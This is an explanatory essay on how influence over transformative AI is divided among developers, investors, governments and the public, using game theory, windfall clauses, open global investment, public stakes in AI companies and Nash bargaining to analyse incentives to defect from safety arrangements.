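# Balance of power among AI stakeholders and cooperation over transformative AI

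## Who has influence over advanced AI, and what counts as defecting?

Transformative AI is AI able to change the economy, science and military power on at least the scale of the industrial revolution. Its stakeholders are all those who can affect its development or are affected by it. Companies develop the systems, investors pay for them, governments can permit or forbid them, and members of the public use them, work alongside them and sometimes resist them. These stakeholders could all gain from a common arrangement, such as a rule that developers test a system thoroughly before release. But a party that quietly broke the rule while everyone else kept it might gain even more. One proposed remedy is to spread influence among the stakeholders so that each can hold the others to the arrangement.

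Influence is the ability to change what developers build or how people use it. A person can receive money from AI without having any.

### The four groups and their levers

Developers have the most direct influence over advanced AI, since they choose what to build and whether to release it. Industry produced over nine in ten of the notable AI models that appeared in 2025, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as cited in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* (Daly, 2026). Developing these models is very expensive. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, disclosed $417 billion in future computing and infrastructure leases when it filed to sell shares to the public.

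AI developers with large bills depend on investors, who can decline to fund them and some of whom vote their shares. Anthropic (2026) announced that its November 2026 share sale raised about $119.5 billion before costs, and about $26 billion came from seven companies that bought stock with no general vote. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts Amazon's stake at 14.6 percent and Google's at 13.4 percent, also without general votes. Such investors may still have influence through supply contracts. Five of the seven buyers also sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners, and suppliers' contracts govern when the company can draw financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Zinner adds that these rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to apply pressure.

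The four groups are roles, and one organisation can play several. Google, for example, develops its own models, and also owns part of a rival developer and supplies it.

Governments decide what companies may build and sell, buy AI for their own offices and armies, and can take over a company as a last resort. This influence is hard to measure in dollars, but *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026), gives a rough indication. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at 23 percent, assuming superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives this century and does what its controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve only a company leader come to about 8 percent, mainly because the government at home would probably notice a company growing that strong and could step in.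 These are gut estimates, partly run through a simple model, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact numbers.

The public influences AI through voting, work, purchases and protest. This influence is clearest in local fights over data centers, the buildings that house AI hardware. *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026) reports that there were 833 local opposition groups in 49 US states by June 2026, and that they blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of the year. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) estimates that $64 billion in investment was halted in the third quarter. The first figure includes delays, so the drop between the two does not show that opposition is fading. Projects can also be cancelled for reasons other than protest.

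Public opinion alone has less influence. In a September 2026 survey of 2,140 US adults, 64 percent said that AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). But 39 percent trusted neither major party to handle AI well, which makes voting an imprecise way to act on that view.

### Control, blocking and benefit

The word "power" can mean control over decisions, the ability to block them, or a share of the benefits. Anthropic's stock separates control from benefits unusually clearly. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes a single share, held jointly by the seven founders, that carries 50.1 percent of the general vote and no claim on profits. Amazon's holding gives it a large claim on profits but almost no vote. A town that refuses a data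 center can block its construction, but it has no say in which model the company trains elsewhere and gets no share of the revenue.

A balance of power is a distribution of influence in which no single party can impose its will on the rest. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on AI and law that counts AI itself as an actor alongside people, the state and enterprises, uses a somewhat stricter test: each actor must be able to check the power of the others effectively. The difference matters when parties combine, because two of them might dominate a third even if neither could alone.

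Power can be balanced even when shares are unequal. If three parties hold 49, 49 and 2 votes and a majority decides, any two can outvote the third, so the party with 2 votes tips the result as often as the others do. In the general vote at Anthropic, one side holds 50.1 percent and the other 49.9, so the larger side wins whenever its members agree, despite the nearly equal shares. (That vote fills only three of the seven board seats; a separate trust elects the other four.) Equality among groups also differs from equality among persons, which is what an egalitarian allocation requires. If the founders of a company and the public each had one vote as groups, seven founders would have as much weight as several hundred million people.

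Mere plurality is a separate case, since ten developers who cannot inspect or stop one another still count as a plurality. If any of them could release a dangerous system alone, adding an eleventh would increase the danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrating power nor spreading it is automatically safe. The consequences depend on whether someone can hold the powerful to account and contest their decisions.

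### What counts as defecting

To defect is to break or refuse a common arrangement for private gain. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) defines the term more narrowly for companies. A developer cooperates if it maintains an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, which covers safety, security and social impact, and defects if it doesn't. Companies can cooperate in this sense while still competing, as when two of them race to build the better product but both keep up their testing.

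The clearest case of defection is a developer that skips safety tests to release a month earlier. An investor defects by pressing a company to put returns ahead of its promises to everyone else, for example by making the next round of funding depend on a faster release. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, argues that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, despite their different legal forms, all resolve such tensions in favour of financial interest, because the cost of training and running AI systems forces them to keep raising money. If she is right, investors can exert this pressure without a vote, and perhaps without even contacting the company.

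A government defects when it uses its powers as regulator or customer against a company outside the agreed rules. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a federal court in California ruled in August 2026 that the US Department of War had retaliated unlawfully with a supply-chain designation, which restricts purchases from a supplier. The public defects if it lets investors build an industry on the promise of secure ownership and then votes to expropriate them. Ackerman (2026) calls for a public takeover in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, arguing that oligarchs should not hold a weapon of mass destruction.

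Someone who shares Ackerman's view would deny that this is defection and would say that the companies broke trust first. Defection means breaking an arrangement, so where the parties never agreed on one, each can describe its own move as self-defence. By this definition, most of the data center protesters are not defecting. A town that refuses a permit under the ordinary planning rules, for example, is using a veto that the arrangement gave it.

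### Two games

Game theorists use small tables to study the temptation to defect. In each table below, A and B are two developers, or two states, and each chooses whether to cooperate. The first number in a cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking affects what each side will want to do.

The prisoner's dilemma looks like this:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
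|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets more by defecting (4 instead of 3 if B cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if B defects). B has the same incentive, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if they both cooperated.

In the coordination game, which also goes by the names stag hunt and trust dilemma, only the payoff to a lone defector changes, from 4 to 2:

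| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A defects** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A does best to cooperate if B cooperates and to defect if B defects. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable. A's choice depends on how likely A thinks B is to cooperate, and with these numbers A should cooperate if that probability is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, A does best to defect even if A is certain that B will cooperate.

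Safety spending by rival companies looks more like the prisoner's dilemma, at least where being first is worth a lot. Askell and colleagues describe one company trimming its safety work to gain speed, which lowers the others' expected ranking and leads them to trim theirs too. All of them end up about where they were in the race, but with riskier products. The argument depends on a first-mover advantage, and Askell and colleagues concede that there may not be one, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. They argue that drug companies, which also care about speed, do not race to the bottom in the same way because regulation, liability and the market already make them bear much of the cost of unsafe products. Companies that interact repeatedly can also reward cooperation and retaliate against defection, which brings the payoffs closer to those of the coordination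 game, although very fast progress in AI would leave fewer rounds for this.

The case is more disputed for states. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They grant that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first, assumptions that might motivate the United States to race. But they argue that even on these assumptions, a race raises the risks of war between great powers, loss of control of the systems, and damage to liberal democracy, so a state should prefer joint restraint. Whether a state would agree depends on the payoff it expects from defecting alone. A government sure that it could win and keep control of the system would put that payoff at 4, while one that expects to lose control would put it at 2 or lower.

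A government that races could be in either a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that President Trump has resisted a slowdown because of concern that China would gain an advantage, a reason that fits both games. Solid proof that China had stopped would be enough to change his mind in the coordination game, but would make no difference in the prisoner's dilemma. *The Closing Window* (2026) in effect assumes the coordination game, since it holds that states will likely accept prolonged restraint only if they are confident that their rivals do the same.

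Both tables simplify a good deal. Askell and colleagues point out that cooperation comes in degrees, that a company may underinvest in safety unintentionally, and that it is hard to tell when someone has broken a vague agreement. This last problem is severe for the "morally binding" commitment that AI executives signed at the White House in September 2026, because, according to Görgen (2026) in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, it names no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions.

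### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues derive five conditions from a general version of these tables. Write *a* for the payoff from mutual cooperation, *b* for cooperating while the other side defects, *c* for defecting while the other side cooperates, and *d* for mutual defection. Let *p* be the probability that the other side cooperates. Cooperating is then the better choice when

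*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

In a coordination game, where *a* exceeds *c* and *d* exceeds *b*, this rearranges to *p* > (*d* − *b*) / [(*a* − *c*) + (*d* − *b*)]. The right-hand side is the level that trust must exceed for cooperation to be worthwhile. With the numbers above, it is one half. The table changes one payoff at a time to show how each condition helps.

| Condition | Meaning | Example of a change | Trust then needed |
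|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each side expects the other to cooperate | *p* rises | 1/2, as before |
| Shared upside | Mutual cooperation pays well | *a* from 3 to 5 | 1/4 |
| Low exposure | Cooperating alone costs little | *b* from 0 to 0.5 | 1/3 |
| Low advantage | Defecting alone gains little | *c* from 2 to 1 | 1/3 |
| Shared downside | Mutual defection is bad for all | *d* from 1 to 0.5 | 1/3 |

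A balance of power most directly affects the advantage of defecting alone, which shrinks if the other parties can block a defector's data centers, cut off its funding or fine it. Exposure may fall too, because a party that keeps some influence can still protect itself after others break their word. Trust could also grow, since Askell and colleagues treat trust and incentives as reinforcing each other, and a party has more reason to expect cooperation from someone who would lose by defecting. Shared upside depends mostly on how the parties divide the benefits, which influence affects only indirectly. Shared downside depends largely on how dangerous the technology is, though a regulator that fines every careless developer also makes mutual carelessness more expensive.

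However, they also argue that the problem is worse when the front-runners are close, because a small saving on safety can then decide who leads. A balance of power between developers and governments might therefore reduce the advantage of defecting, while a balance among developers might increase it.

### Cooperative AI and the claim to test

The field of cooperative AI studies such problems. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) defines it as AI research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. This requires the ability to understand other agents, communicate with them, make commitments, and build institutions, which range from informal norms to legal systems. In one of the paper's examples, a driver blocks a lane while waiting for a parking space. The driver would let the cars behind pass if their drivers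 could credibly promise not to take the space, but without such a promise everyone waits. A self-driving car would face the same problem on behalf of its principal, the person for whom it acts. The paper led to a $15 million foundation for work of this kind, according to GovAI's short summary of the same title. Dafoe and colleagues also warn that a group skilled at cooperating can use the skill to exclude others, and that some cooperative abilities are close to coercive ones. Companies that agree to end a price war, for example, are cooperating at their customers' expense.

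The claim to test is that if influence is spread widely enough, no party gains by defecting, meaning that *c* is below *a* for every stakeholder in the notation above. This requires more than a balance of power, because a developer that could never impose its will on the rest might still profit from skipping a safety test, which requires nobody's permission and may go unnoticed. Even if the claim holds, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game, where mutual defection remains stable and the parties still need enough trust to move to cooperation.

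## Does a guaranteed share of the gains remove the reason to defect?

A stakeholder that can count on a good share of the gains from transformative AI has less reason to defect. Fines and vetoes discourage defection by lowering what a lone defector can get, whereas a guaranteed share raises the payoff from cooperating. A guaranteed share might therefore work even on a party too strong for the others to punish.

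### The condition for staying in

In the most extreme kind of defection, one party tries to take everything. A developer or a state might race ahead, for instance, hoping that its lead will let it dictate terms to everyone else. Write *u* for utility, meaning how much a party values a given amount of resources, and *w* for its chance of winning. If a failed attempt would leave it with nothing, it does best to stay in as long as

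*u*(guaranteed share) ≥ *w* × *u*(everything).

Suppose four parties can divide 99 units of resources equally, getting 24.75 each. If utility is linear, meaning each extra unit is worth as much as the last, this share is worth a quarter of the whole, and a party defects once its chance of winning the race passes 25 percent. The arrangement is fragile because, if someone is bound to win, the four chances add up to 100 percent, so at least one party's chance exceeds 25 percent unless all four chances are equal.

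Most people don't value resources this way, since a second house usually matters less than a first. The utility function *u*(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + 1) levels off, giving 0.5 for one unit, 0.9 for nine, and 0.99 for all 99. The guaranteed share of 24.75 gives about 0.96, which is 97 percent of the value of having everything. A party would defect only if it were more than 97 percent sure of winning.

Racing itself may also be dangerous. If it has a 20 percent chance of destroying everything, including what the racer hoped to win, the right-hand side of the condition shrinks by a fifth. The table gives the chance of winning above which a party defects.

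| | Linear utility | Utility that levels off |
|---|---|---|
| **Racing destroys nothing** | 25% | 97% |
| **20% chance that racing destroys everything** | 31% | never |

The last entry is "never" because the threshold would be above 100 percent.

If racing destroys nothing, a party with the levelling-off utility races only when its chance of winning exceeds (*R* + 1)/(*R* + *n*), where *R* is the number of units and *n* the number of parties. With four parties, that threshold is 62.5 percent for 4 units and 99.7 percent for 999, so an equal split deters better as the total grows. The shape of a party's utility matters far more than the exact odds. A 3 percent chance of destruction is enough to deter a party with the levelling-off utility that is otherwise certain to win, whereas a party with linear utility would race at anything below 75 percent.

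Smaller defections follow the same pattern. If a developer could raise its share from 24.75 to 26 units by skipping a safety test, it would accept an added risk of destruction of almost 5 percent with linear utility, but only about 0.2 percent with the levelling-off utility.

The condition assumes that a party forfeits its share if it defects and fails. Suppose instead that every loser keeps 10 units and the winner takes the remaining 69. Losing is then fairly comfortable, and the levelling-off threshold drops from 97 to about 68 percent. But the cushion also reduces the fear of being left with nothing, which can lead a party to race even if it doesn't want to dominate anyone. Whether the cushion makes racing more or less likely depends on whether ambition or fear drives the parties.

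### Not knowing who will win, and having plenty

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) ask how the prospect of superintelligence should change the policies people favour, whatever their politics. They argue for sharing the gains widely on two grounds, uncertainty and abundance.

The argument from uncertainty starts from the fact that nobody can be sure when or where advanced AI will arrive, or who will build it. Bostrom and his co-authors compare this to the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose the principles of their society without knowing their own place in it. Here the ignorance is real, though only partial. Most actors value extra wealth less the more they have, so they would gain from a kind of insurance in which the eventual winner shares some of the gains with everyone else.

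Bostrom and colleagues extend this to power. They suggest that most people would much rather be certain of power over one life, their own, than have a 10 percent chance of power over ten lives and a 90 percent chance of none. They conclude that a wide distribution of power is desirable, at least wide enough that individuals keep decent control over their own lives.

A guaranteed share of the gains is a form of insurance, so it appeals less to a front-runner in AI as its lead becomes clear. How much less depends again on the shape of its utility. A party with linear utility and a 40 percent chance of winning would turn down a guaranteed quarter of the gains, while one whose utility levels off would still want it with a 90 percent chance. Overconfidence has a similar effect. If each of four rivals believes it has a 40 percent chance, at least some of them must be wrong, but all four will race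 if their utility is linear.

The argument from abundance is that superintelligence could make the economy so large that a small fraction of it would satisfy many wishes almost completely. Bostrom and colleagues imagine an economy in which 5 percent of output would give every person on Earth $40,000 a year, plus excellent healthcare and other services. They calculate that this would require world output to grow by a factor of 50 to 75 from its 2017 level, or about six doublings. They also imagine a state so rich that spending 0.1 percent of its output on foreign aid could give everyone an excellent quality of life. It might hardly matter whether such a state gave 0.1, 1 or 10 percent, but giving nothing would be enormously worse.

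They call this minimal generosity epsilon-magnanimity, after the letter mathematicians use for a very small positive quantity. The idea applies to values as well as incomes. A planner who cares mostly about consumers and slightly about animals might allow factory farming in a poor society because it makes meat cheap. In a rich enough society, the same planner would discourage it because even a slight concern would outweigh the trivial cost. A planner with no concern for animals would never discourage it, however rich the society became. Bostrom and colleagues argue that in such a world, making sure generosity isn't zero matters more than raising its average level.

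They see two ways to secure a decent minimum for everyone. One is a balance of power, in which many actors with different values each keep some influence over the future. The other is a single, extremely powerful actor that happens to be slightly generous. These routes affect the temptation to race differently, because a party that expects any winner to be generous has the cushion described above and so risks less by trying to win itself.

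These arguments are about which policies are desirable. Whether they also give reason to expect a powerful party to settle for its share depends on what that party wants.

### Parties that a share may not satisfy

Bostrom (2025) gives an extreme version of the argument from abundance in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. If one slightly generous person ended up with 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1 percent, everyone now alive could have 10 solar systems. He also gives several reasons why this prospect might not reassure anyone.

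Many actors have positional preferences, meaning they want more than others have. If a party cares only about its percentage of the total, its utility is linear in that percentage, and the chance of winning it needs to justify defecting stays at 25 percent however large the total grows. If it cares only about having more than anyone else, an equal share is worthless to it, and any chance of winning is enough to justify defecting. Most parties probably care about both their standing and their comfort. If the party in the worked example gives one fifth of the weight to its percentage of the total, the threshold falls from 97 to about 83 percent. If it gives half the weight, the threshold falls to 61 percent.

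States are likely to care a great deal about how they compare with rivals, because military security depends on relative strength. Bostrom notes that any large enough gap in economic development would probably lead to a gap in military power. A state whose economy grew tenfold while its rival's grew a hundredfold would be much richer than before, but might well feel less safe.

A company's investors usually hold many other assets, so a second billion dollars from that company is worth about as much to them as the first. A company that serves such investors faithfully will behave as if its utility were linear in money, even though every person involved has a utility that levels off.

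For some ideological goals, too, extra resources never lose their value. A movement that wants as many people as possible to live by its creed will value the last galaxy as highly as the first, and so will a utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible. Other goals conflict directly. If one party wants to ban a practice everywhere and another wants to continue it, no amount of resources will satisfy both. Bostrom and colleagues therefore limit their argument to values that a finite amount of resources can satisfy and that nobody opposes except because of the resources they would use. People with unlimited goals may be rare, but one of them in charge of a leading developer or a powerful state would be enough to upset the arrangement.

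A party that would be satisfied with a share may still doubt that the abundance will come. If it expects the four parties to have only 4 units between them, its threshold is 62.5 percent rather than 97 percent. Bostrom worries that, in the run-up to superintelligence, the promise will not seem realistic enough to stop people from making desperate moves. He thinks shares in AI companies would reassure them more, partly because owners can watch "numbers go up" along the way. The party must also believe that the others will still honour its share once they have grown stronger.

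Finally, a share of the money may come without any say in how AI is developed. A pensioner with a guaranteed income from AI cannot stop a developer from skipping a safety test, although the pensioner would suffer from the resulting disaster as much as anyone. The worked example leaves this out because it holds the danger of racing fixed, when people with influence could reduce it. But if Bostrom and colleagues are right that people mainly want control over their own lives, a small but secure amount of influence could satisfy most of them.

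### The windfall clause

Under a windfall clause, AI developers promise to give away a large share of any extremely high profits. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the idea in 2020, originally for reasons of fairness. The promise costs a company little when it is made, because such profits are still a remote possibility. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses game theory to study whether the clause would also make an AI race safer, and whether companies would want to sign it.

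They started from a race model that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. In that model, each firm chooses how much safety to apply, from none (0) to full (1). Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the firm with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing. Enmity is how bad it is for a firm if a rival wins, as a fraction of how bad a disaster would be.

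Suppose that two firms know each other's capabilities, that the leader is ahead by 0.2, and that enmity is 0.5. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting its rival to overtake. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the rival could draw level by cutting its own safety to 0.2, and winning would then be worth 0.2 to it. Staying behind is also worth 0.2 (half of 0.4), so the rival has no reason to overtake, but it would have a reason if the leader chose any higher level of safety. The leader therefore stops at 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent.

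Now suppose the winner must give part of its prize to good causes, and both firms value a donated dollar at 80 cents. This pledge narrows the gap between winning and losing, so the rival has less reason to overtake and the leader can take more safety precautions. The table applies the formulas of Bova and colleagues to this example.

| Part of the prize pledged | Chance of avoiding disaster | Value to the winner | Value to the loser |
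|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 72% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 66% | 100% | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| All | 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The winner does best by pledging about two thirds of the prize, which is enough to make certain there will be a prize to divide. Pledging more would shrink the winner's share without adding safety.

The pledge works by leaving less to compete for. It has an advantage over a simple guaranteed share because it does not need utility to level off as the prize grows. In the model, utility is linear in the size of the prize.

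Bova and colleagues also considered firms that decide before they know who is ahead. Their main example has two firms and a roughly 23 percent chance of disaster without a clause. Both firms gain from pledging the whole prize as long as they value a donated dollar at 60 cents or more. Firms have more reason to sign when the race is more dangerous, which happens when there are more competitors, when they are closer together, or when they mind losing more. In a very dangerous race, a firm expects so little without the clause that it would sign even if it considered funding good causes only slightly better than a disaster.

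The firms may learn their positions after signing. Bova and colleagues find that they would rarely want to scrap the clause at that point, although the leader would often like to weaken it. There is an exception for a leader so far ahead that it can already afford full safety. The clause would only cost it money, so it would refuse to join late. This is a good reason to get signatures early, while every firm can still imagine losing. (A firm that has already won no longer needs the safety that its pledge bought, and may be strong enough to obstruct the courts.)

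The model's most questionable premise is that firms care what happens when they don't win. To a firm that cares only about its own profit, losing to a rival or giving the money away is as bad as a disaster. In the model, a pledge of any size then does nothing to improve safety. The clause suits founders who would be glad to see the money cure diseases, but investors who want a return may value a donated dollar at close to nothing. Who chooses the causes also matters, since every firm must find them acceptable.

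In the version that Bova and colleagues analyse, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. This protects signatories from giving an outsider an advantage, but it also lets any single firm, including the most reckless, block the clause. A pledge of profits also would not necessarily share the other benefits of winning. Bova and colleagues note that the prize could be market share or economic power, and these are harder to donate than cash.

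### Open global investment

Bostrom's 2025 proposal would spread ownership before anyone wins the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of work. One or more companies would develop AGI, and investors worldwide could buy their shares. The host country's government would regulate the companies but commit not to seize them. Bostrom thinks the situation in June 2025 already loosely resembled this model, so he offers it partly as a reason to resist nationalisation.

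He illustrates the design with a single American company. Anyone in the world could buy ordinary shares with one vote each. Shares with 10 or 1,000 votes might be available only to citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI, and some of the 1,000-vote shares might go to founders. Foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, could also buy shares, perhaps up to 20 percent per country. The US government could still block unsafe products or halt development until the company met safety standards.

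Much of the design is meant to make seizure difficult. The company could hold some of its intellectual property through foreign subsidiaries and spread its data centers over several countries, whose governments could take them over if the United States broke its word. Bostrom even considers remote off-switches that would let data centers run only while enough foreign governments kept sending signed messages. No single country could then stop the company, but two thirds of them together could.

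He has three reasons for the plan. Property rights rest on old and familiar laws, which may hold up better under strain than an institution invented for AGI. Wide ownership gives powerful people at home and abroad a personal reason to protect the company. The plan is also realistic, because it requires less of the people who now hold power than the alternatives do. A global project under the United Nations might be fairer, but those people might never agree to it.

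Shares for powerful people are meant to give those most able to break the arrangement a reason to stay in it. Bostrom compares this to multinational companies bringing in prominent local families as co-investors when they build in countries with unreliable courts. A senator or general with a large holding would lose money if the government seized the AI company. A rival state with a holding would gain from the company's success, so it would have less reason to race against it or sabotage it.

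However, a rival state can own shares and also build its own AGI. It keeps its ordinary shares even if it joins the race, so they soften a defeat as well as reward cooperation. The high-vote shares come closer to being conditional on cooperation, and Bostrom suggests that the United States could use them as a bargaining chip. He admits that rivals would still build their own systems, even if they had invested heavily and trusted the United States to respect their property, because they would fear depending on a technology that it could stop exporting. He expects shareholding to reduce the urgency or scale of their projects only slightly, though it might be the deciding factor if racing became obviously and extremely dangerous.

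#### Is it more equal than a national project?

Bostrom also argues that the model is comparatively fair, using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything). He estimates that worldwide stock ownership has a coefficient of about 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned by the US government would have a coefficient of about 0.96, even if every American had an equal stake, because Americans are only 4.2 percent of the world's population and everyone else would have nothing. He adds that taxes on the companies and their shareholders would make open investment even more equal by comparison, since many countries would collect them.

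The comparison shows that a national project can be less equal than a stock market. But both figures are close to the maximum, and the lower one assumes ownership of AGI companies would follow the same pattern as stocks in general, but founders and early investors hold large blocks of the leading developers. The comparison is also much weaker for influence than for money. If 1 percent of a company's shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one, the holders of that 1 percent would have 91 percent of the votes. Bostrom says votes and profits should ideally both be widely spread, but his example lets founders hold the strongest shares. Anthropic's founders already hold a majority of its general vote.

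Equality and deterrence may also conflict. To deter expropriation, the largest stakes should go to the people who could carry it out or prevent it, and most of them are already rich or powerful. Bostrom concedes that each person in a poor country would have very little influence, but argues that they would probably have even less under a national project or a privately held company, and that governments, charities or religious organisations could buy shares on their behalf.

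#### Would the owners accept restraint?

Owners who have reason to protect a company from seizure also have reason to protect it from costly regulation. If safety required a pause of several years, shareholders all over the world would lose money, including some of the officials who had to decide on the pause. Bostrom sees the model as a kind of double veto, in which either the company or the government can stop a dangerous project. That works only if the two judge the danger independently, but shared ownership gives them a common interest in going ahead.

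The effect on a race between companies is less clear. An investor who owns shares in every leading developer gains little when one overtakes another, so widespread ownership could weaken competition if such investors had voting rights and used them. Bostrom leaves open whether there should be one AGI company or several. A single company could slow down for safety without being overtaken, but the government might have to ban or merge its competitors, which would remove one of the checks that a balance of power relies on.

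The model also makes founders and early investors enormously rich. People who think this group has endangered everyone else will find that hard to accept, although ordinary taxes could recover part of the gain. The model also depends on the host government's restraint. To secure this, Bostrom suggests laws, treaties and repeated public pledges, but he also expects AGI companies to be tempting targets, because they would earn vast profits, employ few people, and perhaps be blamed for mass unemployment.

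### Public stakes in AI companies

Bostrom warns that people who own no part of an AGI company may resent it, and suggests that states, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds) should hold some of the shares. In 2026, politicians and AI companies made several similar proposals.

OpenAI suggested a Public Wealth Fund in its April 2026 policy document, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*. The fund would give every citizen a stake, including those with no money in financial markets, as Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* reports. According to The Decoder, it would invest in AI companies and the wider economy, and the document names OpenAI itself among the few firms in which the gains might otherwise concentrate. OpenAI describes the document's ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory."

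By July, OpenAI was in early talks about giving the US government a 5 percent stake, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that other leading AI companies each do the same, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (2026). Vice President JD Vance had indicated in June that the White House would support government ownership of AI stock. But a government stake would not necessarily give the public a share of the gains. An analysis in Fortune (2026) points out that income from the government's stock holdings returns to the government with no use defined in advance, and that no existing rule would direct it to people who lose work or income because of AI.

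In October, shortly before its share sale, Anthropic pledged at least 5 percent of its shares to a public-benefit fund. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, describes the pledge in the context of an increasingly negative public reaction to AI. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reports that the fund may focus on the labour market, and that Elon Musk promised to give every child in America one share of his company SpaceX. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public*, report that OpenAI was also exploring ways to share its profits.

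Senator Bernie Sanders wants a far larger transfer. His June 2026 bill would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies and put the shares in a sovereign wealth fund. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5 percent of the fund each year would give everyone in America more than $1,000. Later growth is meant to help pay for healthcare, education and housing, which the fund could also support directly, according to Newsday.

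These sums are far from abundance. A 5 percent stake in the same companies would be a tenth as large as Sanders's fund and, at the same rate, would pay each American about $100 a year. Sanders's fund would have to grow about fortyfold to pay the $40,000 that Bostrom and colleagues imagine, and even then it would pay only Americans. Someone who has lost a job to AI is unlikely to stop demanding expropriation in return for $1,000 a year. But a stake grows with the companies, so it could become a strong reason to cooperate if the gains are vast. It would leave its owner with little if the boom fails.

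A fund might also have to give up influence to make the payments. AI companies that are struggling to make a profit may pay no dividends, and if the fund sells shares to raise cash, it loses the votes attached to them.

A public stake may also weaken the public's other ways of influencing AI companies. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making money. A government that owns part of a company loses money when it fines or restrains that company, and may feel pressure to rescue it. The same is true, on a smaller scale, of public pension funds, and *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* (Hornstein) reports that some already stand to gain from Anthropic's rise. For the companies, a 5 percent stake could be a reasonable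 price for making the public less likely to turn against them. Whether it is a good bargain for the public depends on how much regulation the public would give up in exchange.

A stake as large as the one Sanders proposes raises the opposite problem, because one party's guaranteed share comes out of another's. Sanders argues that the public is owed the stake because AI rests on humanity's collective knowledge. Investors could see the tax as the kind of expropriation that open global investment is supposed to rule out, and might wonder whether another would follow. Analysts who spoke to The Center Square warned that the bill would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and push them to move abroad. If the companies can move easily, the option of leaving limits how much the public can take.

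Sanders's bill would also give the public a say through an independent commission, which would use the fund's votes to block decisions it thought would harm Americans. If the tax gave the fund exactly half the votes in a company, the commission could block any proposal that needed a majority, but would need support from other owners to pass one. The president would nominate all seven commissioners from names that Congress supplied, and the Senate would have to confirm them. A party that held the presidency and dominated Congress might therefore gain a veto over every leading American developer, even though the list of names would have to be bipartisan.

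## Which division of influence would no party or coalition reject?

Giving every stakeholder a share of the gains doesn't determine how large each share should be. A party will reject a division if it could do better with no agreement. Two parties may also reject a division together, even if neither would gain by leaving on its own.

The examples below divide 100 units, which stand for everything the parties value in an arrangement, including a say over what developers build. They assume that parties can divide influence as finely as money, although some forms of influence, such as a veto, cannot be split.

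### What two parties would settle for

Suppose an agreement between a developer and a government would be worth 100 units in total. Without one, the developer would get 40, perhaps by moving abroad, and the government would get 10. These amounts are their outside options. Neither party will accept less than its outside option, but the developer could still get anything from 40 to 90.

The mathematician John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), looked for a rule that would pick out a single agreement. His rule had to meet four conditions:

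- The agreement is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other available agreement is better for one party without being worse for the other.
- If the parties are in identical positions, they gain equally.
- Changing the scale of a party's utility, like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit, makes no difference.
- If the parties would choose an agreement from a long list, they would also choose it from any shorter list that includes it. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

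Only one rule meets all four. It chooses the agreement that maximises

(A's utility − A's outside option) × (B's utility − B's outside option).

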